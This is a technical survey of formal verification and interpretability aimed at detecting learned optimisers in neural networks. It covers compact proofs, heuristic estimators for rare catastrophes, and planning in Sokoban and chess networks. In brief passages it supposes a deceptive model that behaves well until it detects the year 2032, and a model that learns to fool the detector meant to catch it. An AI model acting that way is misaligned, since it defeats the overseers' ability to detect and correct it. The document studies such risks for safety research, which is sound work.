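Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention head and no MLP. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one can feasibly prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the researchers use the number of operations to measure the proof's length.

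The attention head gives each number a weight, and the output depends mainly on a mixture of the numbers in those proportions. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 5, 3, 10, 9, the number 10 gets about 77% of the weight, 9 gets 22%, and the others share less than 1%. The head then copies what it attends to, so 10 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the attention head have little effect.

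A first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the model is right about 5, 3, 10, 9, it's enough to check inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 10, 9 and 3, 3, 10, 9. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. This "cubic" proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

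Even shorter proofs avoid checking all combinations of three values by considering the worst case for each part of the model separately. The resulting bound can be very loose. Suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where f = 5y, g = −5y + z, y is 0 or 1, and z is 0 or 0.1. The y terms cancel, so the minimum is 0. If we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 − 5 = −5, because we've assumed y = 0 for f and y = 1 for g.

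Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of g over z into f. The first part is then always 0.05 and the remainder is at least −0.05, which gives the correct minimum of 0. This works when g depends mostly on y, and understanding the mechanism shows where it does. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the 151 models. The last column estimates how many free parameters the proof's description leaves unexplained.

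| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, using the main attention pattern and a bound on the rest | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the rest | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

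Shorter proofs generally left fewer parameters unexplained but gave weaker guarantees. For models this small, the sub-cubic proofs are only 8 to 16 times shorter than the cubic proof and lose at least a quarter of the guaranteed accuracy. The difference in length would be larger if there were more possible values, because the length of the sub-cubic proofs grows only with the square of the number of values.

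Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that fit the description more closely. Proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of each number gave higher guarantees when this pattern accounted for more of the model's attention. The relationship was moderate even for the method where it was clearest (R² = 0.41).

These proofs establish an input-output property, because accuracy depends only on the model's outputs. The methods are valid for any model with this architecture, whatever its mechanism, so if the description of the mechanism is wrong, the guarantee is weak but still true. A strong guarantee from a short proof is therefore evidence for the description, but does not prove it.

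The main obstacle is that the bounds on small errors accumulate. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple pattern plus what looks like noise. Suppose a calculation contains 100 independent errors, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will usually be around 0.1 in size, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for a sum of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the actual errors in a network don't accumulate in the same way. If so, the problem would get worse with every layer.

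Researchers have since extended compact proofs to MLP layers and to networks that learn group operations, such as combining two permutations. Group operations are a good test of whether proofs can help choose between explanations, because two teams had published inconsistent mechanisms for the same model trained on this task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, since this method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. But a proof can favour one explanation only if the competing explanations lead to different guarantees or proof lengths.

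### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has concluded that proof may be the wrong standard. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a lack of structure is hard to prove, even where nobody seriously doubts it. For example, the digits of π look random, but no one has proved that they are evenly distributed. The center therefore proposes to assume by default that there is no structure, and to revise that assumption when someone points out a reason to.

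A program that works this way is a heuristic estimator. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, it uses whatever arguments it receives to form a "subjective expected value" of some quantity. For example, it could estimate the probability that at least one 256-bit input makes the hash function SHA-256 output only zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. An argument that revealed a pattern in the function would change this estimate. The estimate can be wrong, unlike the result of a sound proof.

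The Alignment Research Center's current goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025), is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same computing time. The main application would be estimating the probability of rare catastrophes. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while estimating the three chances separately takes about three million runs.

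The estimator receives an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator has to use it. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its answer from the structure instead of extrapolating from examples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. The mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the structure it was given implies that the other inputs behave the same way.

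The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so this programme has a gap similar to the one for "optimisation". The programme also doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation. In the version meant for practical use, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, and the estimator uses it without checking it. Ideally, a verifier's certificate should be checkable, so that no one has to take it on trust.

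The most complete result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any input.

We can do the same by hand for the two-unit network. If x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are also normal, with variance 2. The average ReLU of such a number is 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the average of y is about 1.13. Another layer would make this harder, because y isn't normally distributed. If we kept only its mean of 1.13 and variance of 1.36 and treated it as normal, we would calculate a 17% chance that y is negative, even though y is never negative.

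Wu and colleagues correct for this with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. Their algorithm estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Including higher cumulants improves the estimate but takes longer.

For a network of width n and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε is small enough and the number of layers is fixed. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the algorithm also worked well in experiments with ReLUs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of computation limits, and sometimes matched its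 accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

The new algorithm did particularly well on rare events. Sampling with a budget of N runs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar budget, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in N to within 30%. However, it often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimised it for the hardware.

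The error in these results is an average over random weights, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular network. They also depend on the weights being random, because in a trained network some of the higher cumulants that the algorithm ignores could be crucial. The estimator would then need an explanation that identifies them. The Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) also describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers.

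Hilton's example of a rare failure is a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A good estimator might reveal such behaviour among a vast number of inputs without anyone having to define optimisation. But someone would still have to specify which behaviour is bad by supplying a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and the centre acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it.

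### What a certificate of agreement establishes

If a verifier proves that a description agrees closely enough with a network, some facts about the description also hold for the network. Suppose a circuit's score for each of several plans is always within 0.1 of the network's score. If the circuit's highest-scoring plan leads by more than 0.2 on every input in a given set, the network must choose the same plan on those inputs. We can then study the circuit instead of the network, at least on those inputs.

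A proof that a network matches a description of its mechanism doesn't depend on what the description's terms mean. A verifier can bound the difference between two lists of numbers whether or not they are scores for plans, and the certificate for a feature labeled "compares plans" would be just as valid with any other label.

A complete proof of a network's mechanism may not settle whether the network is an optimiser. For example, the transformers that find the largest of four numbers come close to meeting the specification of a search that scores its candidates and outputs the best one. Their candidates are the four numbers, their attention scores rise with the size of each number, and they almost always output the largest. The objective is extremely simple, and we don't have to read it off the network. Few people would consider these transformers optimisers in any worrying sense. People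 who disagree about this could still accept the same complete proof that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, because they disagree about the definition of an optimiser, not the mechanism.

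## Trained networks that appear to plan

The best-studied candidate for a learned optimiser is a small network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a room of 8 by 8 squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

### The Sokoban network

The network applies its three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square of the level. The reward is 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, minus 0.1 for every step. Training uses model-free reinforcement learning, which means the network is not given a model of the game or a search procedure.

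Guez and colleagues introduced this design in 2019 and argued from its behaviour that it plans, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). One of their reasons was that it solves more levels if it can process the opening position several times before moving. In the 2024 replication, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%.

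Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of the same design. They trained small probes to use the activations at a single square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers then built 200 levels in which one box could take a short route or a long one, and added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to favour the long route. When they added the vectors in the last layer, the agent solved 80.6% of the levels by the long route, compared with 4.1% when they used vectors from random probes.

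*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, first posted in June 2025, shows that individual channels hold the plan, so probes are unnecessary. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will be pushed to the right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. Some of these cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes through the same square.

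To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current position:

| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row shows that the difference isn't just due to the path channels being more numerous.

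They also edited the activations to change the agent's next action. This worked 86.3% of the time for channels that describe box movements and 53.2% for channels that describe the agent's own movements. The measure is generous, because an edit counts as a success if it can produce any of the alternative actions. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 box probe had scored 82.5% on a similar measure, but only 49.3% when they averaged over the alternatives.

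### How the plan forms

Suppose a box has to move right along a corridor to a target. The network first activates the "box right" channels near the box and near the target. Its kernels are small grids of weights applied at every square. They extend these activations one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two halves of the path meet. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue a path straight.

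Walls produce negative activations. When a path hits a wall, the same kernels carry these activations back along it, which erases the last part of the path and lets another route emerge. In a test on 512 levels, making these activations positive prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. If two routes compete at a square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

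The researchers also used this account to fix a failure. The network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15, because activations faded along long paths. Multiplying the weights of the hidden-state update kernels by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. This is good evidence that the researchers are right about what the kernels do.

The researchers found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, and mutual suppression in most of them. They checked only the structure of these networks and didn't repeat the erasures or the edits.

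### Whether it compares plans by an objective

The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the algorithm "planning-like", although the paper presents the network as a mesa-optimiser. Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, when they concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't compare several plans and select the best. They found no activations that represented a plan's value and no sign of two plans at once. Extra thinking also didn't help more on levels where the search algorithm A* had to examine more positions.

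The later work does show two plans at once. In a level with two equally good routes, both appear almost immediately, and the network then suppresses one. The activations behave like scores because the stronger route wins, but they don't measure what training rewards. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should score lower. To test this, the researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with two squares missing from each route. The longer route reached the target with a stronger activation and won. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the shorter one won.

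So the network tends to choose whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest because paths grow one square at a time. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, works in much the same way. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It is clearly a search, even though it doesn't need to compare the lengths of complete paths. Breadth-first search and the Sokoban network would both fail a definition that requires a separate score for every candidate plan, but would probably meet one that requires only several candidates and a test for success.

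### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about the rook's move before it outputs the knight's move.

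They tested this by slightly altering each puzzle's position, moving or removing a piece, and copying the activations at one square from the altered position into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, doing this at the third move's destination (h4 in the example) was equivalent on average to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares was less than a third as big on a logarithmic scale. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero greatly reduced the probability of the correct move in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

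These results come from puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Jenner and colleagues chose these puzzles because they are likely to need look-ahead. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the seventh move, where the signal is weak but detectable. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network rates two moves about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is closer to comparing candidates than anything in the 2024 results, but Cruz can't determine whether it is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, built sparse replacements for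 Leela's MLPs and attention layers, and report that its reasoning runs in parallel.

It is less clear that the comparison determines the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, and the same interventions had similar though somewhat smaller effects, but the final layers overrode its result in favour of safer moves. When they shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

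The network also estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. On these puzzles, Leela would therefore violate a specification that required it to choose the move leading to the position it rates highest, even though the look-ahead mechanism is intact. A proof that covered only the look-ahead circuit would not rule out this failure, because the override happens later in the network.

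Leela's training makes its look-ahead harder to interpret. The network learns to predict how often a separate tree search visited each move, so it may have learned either a compressed form of that search or shortcuts that reproduce the search's results.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

When a prompt contains several example inputs and outputs, a language model can often give the right output for a new input without any change to its weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that the model does this by running gradient descent on the examples as it processes the prompt. The model would then be an optimiser in roughly the 2019 sense, with an objective (the error on the examples) and a series of improving guesses.

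We can see why this is possible from the earlier least-squares problem, with the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with a step size of 0.05, gives w = 0.8. For a new input of 3, the prediction is therefore 2.4. An attention layer without the softmax can multiply each example's output by the product of the old and new inputs, add the results and scale the total by 0.1:

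0.1·(2·(1·3) + 3·(2·3)) = 0.1·(6 + 18) = 2.4.

The two calculations agree for any set of examples, because both equal 0.1 times the new input times the sum of input times output over all the examples. Additional layers can perform additional steps of gradient descent. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* identifies the algorithm in deep transformers as an accelerated version of gradient descent.

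The claim about a single simplified layer is the easiest claim about learned optimisation to prove, because it needs only algebra. But no activation in the layer has to hold the guess w = 0.8. We can describe the same sum as a step of gradient descent or, apart from a scale factor, as a weighted average of past outputs, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer either description.

According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the main rival interpretation is that transformers perform Bayesian inference, combining the examples with prior expectations. The two interpretations can be hard to tell apart because they sometimes predict the same value. Suppose the prior favours values of w near zero, so that the best estimate minimises the squared error plus 5w². For the two points above, this also gives w = 0.8. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 3), however, the gradient step gives 1.1 and the Bayesian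 estimate is about 0.73. A test therefore has to include examples for which the predictions differ.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers trained on randomly generated regression problems. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) examine whether the interpretation is right. One simple test is to reorder the examples. A gradient step on all the examples adds up their contributions, so it gives the same result in any order. If reordering them changes a model's answer, the model isn't computing exactly that step.

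The claim is also difficult to extend beyond regression. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that it is hard to state mathematically what learning gradient descent would mean for general functions.

### Language models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a weaker definition of planning for language models. By this definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" should continue with "an" instead of "a".

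Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters for signs of planning, using transcoders to find the relevant features. The largest model usually chose "an" when it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features for words like "accountant" to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. These effects became much weaker when the model's other features were frozen. The planned word therefore seems to act partly through intermediate steps, instead of simply being associated with "an".

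Longer plans were rare. The larger models could complete a rhyming couplet more than half the time but seldom shaped the line to lead up to the rhyme, whereas earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a feature for "rabbit" that controlled both the rhyme and the words before it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes the evidence of planning as limited and mostly short-term. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where in a model the plan is located and whether it moves during a run.

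This evidence falls far short of showing that a language model searches. A model meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning if one planned word influences the words before it, even if the model never evaluates a second candidate. The evidence also depends on transcoders, and nobody has proved that these match the models closely enough.

Proofs exist for transformers designed to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer that explores a graph of connected points and can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead with k layers, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. It also proves that gradient-based training on suitably chosen examples can produce this construction. These proofs don't show that any particular language model has learned to search.

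### A draft specification for the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network is the most promising case for a formal claim because its plan is easy to read and its mechanism is unusually well understood. The specification below is original to this report and untested. For simplicity, it covers only the first move of a level, when the network's memory is in a known state. X is a set of levels with one box and one target.

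1. **Activations.** For every level in X, if the agent is directly to the left of the box, and the "box right" activation at the box's square exceeds those for the other three directions by at least τ, the network moves right. The same holds for the other directions.
2. **Causal match.** Let B be a bidirectional search that marks squares with directions, starting from the box and the target, and removes marks that lead into walls. For every two levels in X, if we replace any of B's marks in one level with its value from the other, and do the same to the matching activations in the network, B and the network choose the same move.
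3. **Optimisation.** B satisfies D, where D is a formal definition of an optimiser.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the claim about activations, since the claim concerns the input, hidden values and output of a single run. The query would have to specify which channels to add together and correct for many of them being shifted by a square or two from the positions they describe. The network's 1.29 million parameters are not an obstacle, as verifiers have handled larger networks.

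The difficulty is in proving it. Each layer updates its activations as follows:

c = f·c′ + i·j and h = o·tanh(c),

where c′ is the layer's previous memory, h is the activation that we read, and f, i, j and o are gates, each a sigmoid or tanh of a weighted sum. A verifier has to approximate both these curves and their products, and the errors accumulate over nine applications of the layers. On a 10-by-10 grid, which includes the outer walls, the four gates alone take 115,200 values before each move. Levels in X also differ from each other much more than the nearly identical images in a typical robustness query. A current verifier would probably fail to prove the claim for any large set of levels.

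But Sokoban levels are discrete, so we can also prove the claim for a small set of levels by running the network on each one. In an otherwise empty room, there are 64·63·62, or about 250,000, ways to place the agent, one box and one target, and an ordinary computer could check them all. With four boxes and four targets, there are about 17 trillion, even if no box starts on a target. Each of the remaining 55 squares could also contain a wall, so the full set of levels is far too large to check this way.

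The claim may well be false as written. Edits to the box channels failed to redirect the agent about 14% of the time, and the researchers report that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level can alter the chosen route. A counterexample would still be useful, because it would show where the description of the network is wrong or incomplete.

For the causal claim, someone first has to write B in full. The published description doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, which is why X allows only one box. In addition, 21 of the channels still have no label. The alignment map needs little more than a list of channels, their shifts and a threshold for each mark, so it is too simple to be solving the puzzle itself.

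Once B is written, a combined network can express the causal claim like any other interchange condition. The claim would be even harder for a verifier than the claim about activations, because it concerns pairs of levels. Running every case would also take much more computation, because 250,000 levels form about 62 billion ordered pairs, and we would have to test each pair with many possible replacements. With present tools, a proof is therefore realistic for a few thousand levels at most. The published edits don't provide even statistical evidence for this exact claim, because the researchers chose the activation values themselves instead of copying them from another level.

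The claim about optimisation doesn't involve the network, and B is a short program, so if D were precise, someone could probably settle the claim by hand or with a proof assistant. But there is no agreement on D. If D requires a score that falls with the length of a path, B doesn't qualify, because it only marks squares and removes marks. If D requires only that several partial routes compete and that the result depends on which of them reaches the target, B could qualify. If it does, a proof of the causal claim would justify calling the network an optimiser in that sense, but only on the levels in X.

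## Proving that a network does not optimise

If a verifier finds a counterexample to the causal claim about the Sokoban network, then the network doesn't carry out the search B through the listed channels. It might still run a slightly different search, or run B with its marks stored elsewhere. To prove that it runs no search at all, we would have to rule out every algorithm that the definition D counts as a search, under every permitted way of matching that algorithm to the activations.

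### One decomposition or all of them

If we call an algorithm together with its matching a decomposition, the positive and negative claims have opposite forms:

- The network optimises: among the decompositions that D accepts, there is one that matches the network on every input.
- The network doesn't optimise: for every decomposition that D accepts, there is an input on which it fails to match.

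One input is enough to refute a decomposition, but this rules out only that decomposition. A single decomposition that passes on every input would show that the network does optimise.

Safety usually requires proving that a network does not optimise, because a developer about to release a model wants to know that it has no hidden objective. Proving that the model implements some harmless algorithm isn't enough, since a network can match several algorithms at once. Failing to find a search algorithm is only weak evidence that there is none. In the Sokoban network, for example, researchers later found competing routes that Taufeeque and colleagues had missed in 2024.

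Having infinitely many decompositions to exclude isn't always an obstacle. Consider again the network with hidden units p = x + y + 3z and q = x + y − z and output (p + q)/2. We can prove that no linear map matches it to the algorithm that computes T = y + z first and then adds x. If we replace T with its value from a source input, the algorithm outputs x + y′ + z′. Whichever linear map we use, the source can affect the network's patched output only through a weighted sum of p′ and q′:

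a·p′ + b·q′ = (a + b)x′ + (a + b)y′ + (3a − b)z′.

A linear map could agree with the algorithm only if the coefficient of x′ were 0 and the coefficient of y′ were 1. Both coefficients equal a + b, so no linear map works.

This argument excludes infinitely many maps in two lines because linear maps have such a simple form. But it excludes only one algorithm, for a network with no nonlinear units, and D would presumably accept many algorithms. It also requires the maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that if the maps are unrestricted, nearly every large enough network implements some search. The claim that such a network doesn't optimise would then almost always be false, and so impossible to prove.

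### What Rice's theorem excludes

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, might seem to make it impossible to prove that a network does not optimise. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) states the theorem roughly as follows. Let F be a set containing some but not all computable functions. Then no program can correctly determine, for every program e, whether the function e computes is in F. The computable functions include those of programs that never finish on some inputs.

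The proof is short. Suppose a program R could always determine this. Choose a program a whose function is in F and a program b whose function isn't. Now write a program that runs R on its own code, then behaves like b if R's answer is "yes" and like a if it is "no". R's answer about this program is wrong in both cases, so R can't exist. (A standard result, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.)

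Because F is a set of functions, the theorem covers only input-output properties. It therefore applies to the definitions that identify optimisation by its effects, at least for systems that can run any program, but not to the 2019 definition.

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. For example, people have proved that merge sort correctly sorts its input.

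Unlike general programs, feedforward networks always finish after a fixed number of steps, and on a real computer they have finitely many inputs. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, so if each has 32 bits, there are at most 2^160 inputs. We could settle any input-output property by trying them all, which at a billion runs per second would take about 5 × 10^31 years. In principle, we could also settle internal properties by testing every decomposition on every input, as long as D allows only finitely many decompositions, for instance by limiting the number of coefficients in the map and the digits in each coefficient. The question is therefore decidable, but this method is far too slow to use.

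A recurrent network that runs for at most k steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with k copies of its layers, so the theorem does not apply to it either. The theorem applies again if neither the number of steps nor the memory has a limit, because the system may then be able to run any program. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, prove that a programming language that allows branching can express every computable function even if its only commands are to set a variable to zero, copy a variable, add 1, and continue only if two values are equal. A language model that followed such instructions without error, and kept the variables in a file of unlimited size, could run any program.

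If a language model works for days and keeps notes in files, we might as well treat its memory as unlimited. The files are finite, so in principle we could enumerate their contents, but a single gigabyte has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

### Versions for internal properties

Results similar to Rice's theorem do apply to some internal properties. Andrea Asperti proved one for running time, and Baldan and colleagues generalise it. In their example, insertion sort takes time proportional to n² on a list of n items in the worst case, while merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. They prove that no program can always determine whether a given program sorts lists in time proportional to n log n.

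The general version starts from some aspect of how programs run, such as running time, and a rule for when two programs count as equivalent in that aspect. Take any set of programs that contains everything equivalent to one program and nothing equivalent to another. Baldan and colleagues prove that membership of this set is undecidable under three assumptions:

- The programming language can express every computable function.
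- There is a mechanical way to fix some of a program's inputs, including to a value that another program computes, without changing the aspect in question.
- There is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which also preserves that aspect.

These assumptions can fail. A suitable interpreter for running time exists on Turing machines with a single tape, but apparently not on machines with several tapes. The assumption about fixing inputs fails for the number of different variables that a program uses during a run. It implies that the measured quantity is never defined for some program, but this number is defined for every run.

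It's doubtful whether "runs a search" meets the assumptions. Suppose program a doesn't search, but one of its inputs comes from program b, which does. The obvious way to fix that input is to run b before a, but then the combined program searches. Running time avoids this problem because b takes a fixed amount of time on a fixed input, which doesn't affect how the total grows. A definition of search could similarly ignore any search of fixed size, but that would be a strange choice for safety, since one short search could be enough to find a way to cause harm.

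Where the theorem does apply, it also limits verifiers that are sound but incomplete. Baldan and colleagues consider a verifier that certifies programs whose running time grows at least as fast as n³. If it is sound, then for every rate of growth, even exponential, there is a program with that rate that it doesn't certify, so a missing certificate gives no firm information about the program.

A tool that could certify a few kinds of non-optimiser would still be useful, even if it returned no verdict on most programs, because developers could choose to build systems it can certify.

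### The cost of finding circuits

For feedforward networks, the question is decidable, but computing time is the practical limit. Proving an input-output property is NP-complete, and questions about a network's parts can be harder. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classify many such questions for multilayer perceptrons. In the table, "removing" a unit means setting its activation to zero, and a sufficient circuit gives the network's output when all other units are removed.

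| Query | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are there at most u units whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Are there at most k units that carry the output of one run into others when we patch them? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Are there at most k units such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
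| Does the output stay the same when we remove any k or fewer units from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Unknown |

If the answer to an NP question is "yes", there is a short piece of evidence that we can check quickly. The same is true of a coNP question if the answer is "no". When an NP question asks whether there is a circuit that does something on a single input, the evidence could be the circuit itself, because we only have to run it. A Σ₂ᵖ question has the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, …?", so even the right circuit may be hard to check. A Π₂ᵖ question reverses the order and asks "for every circuit, is there an input such that …?"

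The claim that a network doesn't optimise has this last form. So does the claim that no circuit of at most u units agrees with the network on all inputs, which is Π₂ᵖ-complete because its negation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A program that could always decide whether such a circuit exists would settle both the claim and its negation, so neither is harder in that sense. Without such a program, a good guess at the circuit leaves only a verification query to solve, while a failed guess does little to prove that no circuit exists.

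Adolfi and colleagues prove that most of these queries remain hard even when the network has few layers, and that accepting a circuit close to the smallest possible size doesn't help. Limiting the number of units we check works better. To find out whether any combination of 20 particular units matters for one input, we can run the network once for each of the about one million combinations.

As with input-output verification, these results concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues note that we can translate the NP-complete queries into logic problems and use existing solvers, which often do well, but that this doesn't work for the query about circuits that are sufficient on all inputs. They also consider whether trained networks might have structure that makes the queries easier. They think the evidence so far is against this, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful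 or larger than necessary.

It isn't clear how relevant these results are to optimisation. They concern sets of units rather than algorithms, so someone who found a sufficient circuit would still have to determine whether it runs a search. A good definition of optimisation might be easier to check than these queries are to answer, if it excluded most circuits for some simple reason, but nobody has shown that such a definition exists.

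Cryptographic results also show that some deliberately planted behaviour is undetectable in practice.

### Too small or too shallow to search

If a network lacks a resource that every search accepted by D needs, we can exclude all the decompositions at once. Suppose D requires a search to score at least 1,000 candidates, with a separate unit for each score. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it doesn't satisfy D. This proof is complete without any knowledge of the weights. But D would have to be very demanding for such a proof to be informative. If D requires only five candidates, nearly every network has enough units, and a system that considers only five well-chosen plans could still be dangerous.

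A more promising resource is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A program that plays out five chess moves has to compute the position after the first move before the position after the second. If each step took one layer, a network with four layers couldn't compute all five positions.

Unfortunately, a network can take more than one step per layer. In the transformer designed to search graphs, each extra layer almost doubles the number of steps it can look ahead. If the same formula held for 96 layers, the range would be about 10^28 steps, so a limit based on depth alone would rule out nothing of interest in a large language model.

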